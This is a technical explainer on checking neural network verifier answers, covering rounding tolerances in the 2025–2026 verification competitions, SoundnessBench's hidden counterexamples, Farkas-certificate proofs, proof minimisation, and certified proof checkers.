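The organisers of the 2025 competition could penalise SobolBox's false proofs only because other tools had found inputs that broke the same properties. Often only one tool answers a hard query, so a user who doubts the answer needs another way to check it.

### Checking a violation

A SAT answer is the easiest to check, because one run of the network on the reported input is enough, however long the search took.

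Even this can go wrong when the output is very close to its limit, because computers round numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. A program that computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gets 0, while one that does the subtraction first gets 1. Different machines add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

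In 2025 some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, so Kaulen and colleagues also scored the results with a tolerance of one millionth. More counterexamples then counted as valid, and other tools besides SobolBox lost points. Penalties rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV, which dropped from fifth place to sixth.

But a tolerance also changes the property being checked, much as δ-SAT does. In the running example, the requirement y ≤ 2 is true. With a tolerance of a millionth, (1, 0) would count as a violation because its output is above 1.999999, and a tool that had correctly proved the requirement would lose points.

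Ladner and colleagues describe a new rule for 2026. The reported input has to meet its limits exactly, and the organisers compute the output with fixed software on an ordinary processor. If this output breaks the property exactly, they penalise any tool that reported UNSAT. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that reported the input still earns its points, but no tool is penalised. One tool could therefore earn ten points for reporting (1, 0) as a violation of y ≤ 2, and another could earn ten for proving that no violation exists. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the organisers' own computation is rounded too.

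### Hidden counterexamples

A false UNSAT answer is harder to notice than a false SAT answer because it comes with no input to test. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that every property in a benchmark of small vision transformers held. No tool found a counterexample, but Marabou's proofs later turned out to be unsound. In 2026, ACT reported that all 200 properties in the same benchmark hold, and this result is hard to judge for the same reason.

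Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of queries known to be false. They chose a random input near the edge of the allowed region and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin while resisting gradient attacks everywhere else in the region. These two aims conflict, and correcting one attack often undid an earlier correction, so each round of training reused the attacks from the last 300 rounds. They then ran much stronger attacks and kept only the planted counterexamples that these attacks missed, which left 206 across 26 networks.

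Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs. When splitting on neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all ten of the false properties on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of an image with its average. Both tools compute bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which treated the step from one window to the next as always equal to the window's width. When it was not, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the bug, because both gave the same wrong answers. The library's developers have since fixed it.

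The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs out of 30 on one tanh network and two transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with the commercial solver Gurobi, but the cause is unknown. PyRAT gave no false proofs, though it could not run the transformers.

The 2026 competition included 60 queries from a version of this benchmark. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on them, and α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, received one. Vibecheck, the solver built with Claude Code, had no penalties on these queries or on any other regular benchmark. This is encouraging, but tests like these cannot show that a verifier has no bugs, so a user who relies on a particular UNSAT answer needs a proof of it.

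### Farkas certificates and proof trees

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) modifies Marabou to produce a proof whenever it returns UNSAT. The proof is a tree with the same shape as the solver's search. Each branching point records a split on a ReLU, and each leaf contains a list of numbers used to prove that its case is impossible. A separate proof checker confirms that the splits cover both sides of each ReLU and that every leaf is contradictory.

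These numbers are the multipliers from Farkas' lemma, which PICID also uses. To check them, write each linear equation in the leaf with 0 on the right-hand side, and give each variable v a lower and an upper limit. Then multiply each equation by its number and add the results, which gives an equation of the form

c1·v1 + c2·v2 + … + cn·vn = 0.

The left-hand side is largest when each variable with a positive c is at its upper limit and each variable with a negative c is at its lower limit. If this largest value is below 0, the equation cannot hold, and the case is impossible.

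For the running example with the forbidden output y > 2, the leaf in which both ReLUs are active looks like this:

```
Equation                                      Multiplier
x1 + x2 - z1 = 0     first weighted sum           1
x1 - x2 - z2 = 0     second weighted sum          1
z1 - h1 = 0          first ReLU active            1
z2 - h2 = 0          second ReLU active           1
h1 + h2 - y = 0      output                       1
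--------------------------------------------------------
2·x1 - y = 0         sum of the five equations
```

Since x1 is at most 1 and y is above 2, the left-hand side of the sum is always below 0. The certificate for this leaf is the list of multipliers (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The checker adds five equations and compares the result with 0, and it does not need information about how the solver found the multipliers. If the forbidden output were y ≥ 2, the largest value of the left-hand side would be exactly 0 and the certificate would fail, as it should, because the network does reach 2.

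The full proof has two more leaves, as in the earlier branch-and-bound tree. In the leaf where the first ReLU is inactive, y equals h2, and the checker needs the bound that h2 is at most 2. Linear equations alone do not establish this bound, because the solver has not fixed the second ReLU as active or inactive. The proof therefore includes a lemma that h2, the larger of z2 and 0, is at most 2 because z2 is at most 2. Each lemma has its own list of multipliers.

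Proofs of this kind can be very long, since the tree may double in size with each unstable ReLU. Most computer scientists think that no proof format could keep every proof short, because if every UNSAT answer had a proof that a computer could check in polynomial time, every unsatisfiable Boolean formula would have one too.

### The cost of proofs

On the ACAS Xu networks, writing proofs slowed Marabou by only 5.7 per cent on average, and Isac and colleagues found that checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the query. Memory use is a larger drawback, as is the loss of some optimisations. A solver has to switch off any that its proof format does not cover, which is why PICID does not use fast approximate bounds.

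*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* reports that an average ACAS Xu proof contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers, although the networks have only 300 ReLUs. Most of these lists belonged to lemmas that the solver had recorded in case they were useful later. The proofs needed so much memory that 57 of 180 queries ran out at 16 gigabytes.

The paper's method works backwards from each leaf and keeps only the lemmas that the leaf depends on. In the running example, the solver might also have recorded that h1 is at most 2. None of the three leaves uses this lemma, so the method would delete it.

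It can also delete some lemmas that a leaf does use. Suppose the forbidden output is y > 2.5 and the first ReLU is inactive. The contradiction then has 0.5 to spare, because y can be at most 2. If a lemma had lowered the limit on h2 from 2.3 to 2, the proof would still work without it, with 0.2 to spare. The method keeps removing lemmas until it has used up this slack. The best version starts with the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas, since removing one of these may make several others unnecessary. These are its average results:

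| Networks | Lemmas and leaves, before | After | Checking time, before | After | Change in solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66 s | 8 s | +8% |
| Control certificates (cersyve) | 163,592 | 51,493 | 14 s | 3 s | +20% |
| Digit classifier | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s | +10% |
| Wine classifier | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −1% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.3 s | 0.1 s | +7% |
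| Sentence classifiers | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +8% |

On the digit classifier, finding a proof took 1,278 seconds, and checking it originally took even longer. Deleting lemmas during the search also saves memory. With the backwards step alone, no ACAS Xu query ran out of memory, and the number of properties proved rose from 82 to 107.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving the property on a smaller network. The method replaces neurons that have similar ranges with the range of their combined effect. In the running example, removing the first hidden neuron turns the output into h2 plus an unknown number between 0 and 2. The proof then has two parts. The first shows that the smaller network allows everything the original can do, which in this example requires only the range of h1. The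 second shows that the smaller network satisfies the property.

This small network can prove y ≤ 4 but not y ≤ 2.5, because at (1, −1) it allows any output from 2 to 4, while the true output is 2. To prove y ≤ 2.5, the procedure would restore the missing neuron and try again. It can use any fast verifier for these attempts, because it writes a proof only after an attempt succeeds. Elboher and colleagues expect much shorter proofs, but they describe the paper as work in progress and give no measurements.

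The competition's organisers say that a longer-term goal is to require proofs for UNSAT answers. Requiring them now would exclude most of the methods that make the leading tools fast.

### Rounding in the checker

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in proof checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic too. If the contradiction in a leaf is very small, a rounding error could make the checker accept a false proof or reject a correct one.

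*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes an alternative written in Imandra, a programming language with built-in tools for proving that programs are correct. It uses exact numbers and is simple enough that its developers aim to prove it never accepts a false certificate. Exact arithmetic is slow, so the checker has several modes that trade reliability for speed.

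Exact checking removes the verifier's rounding errors but not the network's. The certificate still applies to a network that computes with real numbers, and Szász and colleagues showed that a deployed network, which rounds its results, can behave differently. An engineer who can bound the difference can allow for it by proving a stricter bound. For instance, if rounding never changes the output by more than 0.001, a proof that y ≤ 2.499 guarantees that the deployed network's output is at most 2.5.

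### Certificates for optima and counts

To check that the largest output of the running example is 2, a user needs an input that reaches 2, such as (1, 0), and the three-leaf proof that no input gives a larger output. The input and the proof can come from different tools, such as a gradient attack for the input and Marabou for the proof.

Refuting y > 2 leaves no slack in the leaf that contains the best input. The checker therefore needs exact arithmetic, and the minimiser cannot remove any lemma that tightens the bound in that leaf. Certifying that the maximum lies between 2 and 2.001 avoids both problems and would be precise enough for most engineers.

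A count needs a proof for each region. In the earlier division into boxes for the limit y ≤ 1.5, the bound y ≥ 2·x1 certifies the failing strip, and each of the two safe boxes needs a separate proof. The checker then only has to add up the areas of the boxes and confirm that no two overlap. Unlike an UNSAT proof, this certificate can omit parts of the input space, because a gap only widens the range for the failure rate. The method is difficult because it can require millions of boxes, even for networks with few inputs.

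Statistical guarantees need less computation, but a checker cannot confirm all of their assumptions. It can rerun the tests, but the record does not show that the inputs were drawn at random from the stated distribution. If a network that fails too often has a 5 per cent chance of passing a set of random tests, someone who tries twenty sets and reports only the best has a 64 per cent chance of making the network look safe. Announcing the number of tests and the source of randomness in advance would prevent this.

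It is unclear whether any OMT or counting tool for neural networks produces its own certificates. Marabou's proofs cover only UNSAT answers, so a user would have to assemble the rest of a certificate from separate queries. Certified counting is more advanced for Boolean formulas. Randal Bryant, Wojciech Nawrocki, Jeremy Avigad and Marijn Heule presented checkable certificates for exact counts in 2023, and Yong Kiam Tan and colleagues did the same for approximate, hashing-based counts in 2024. Both methods could in principle apply to binarised networks.
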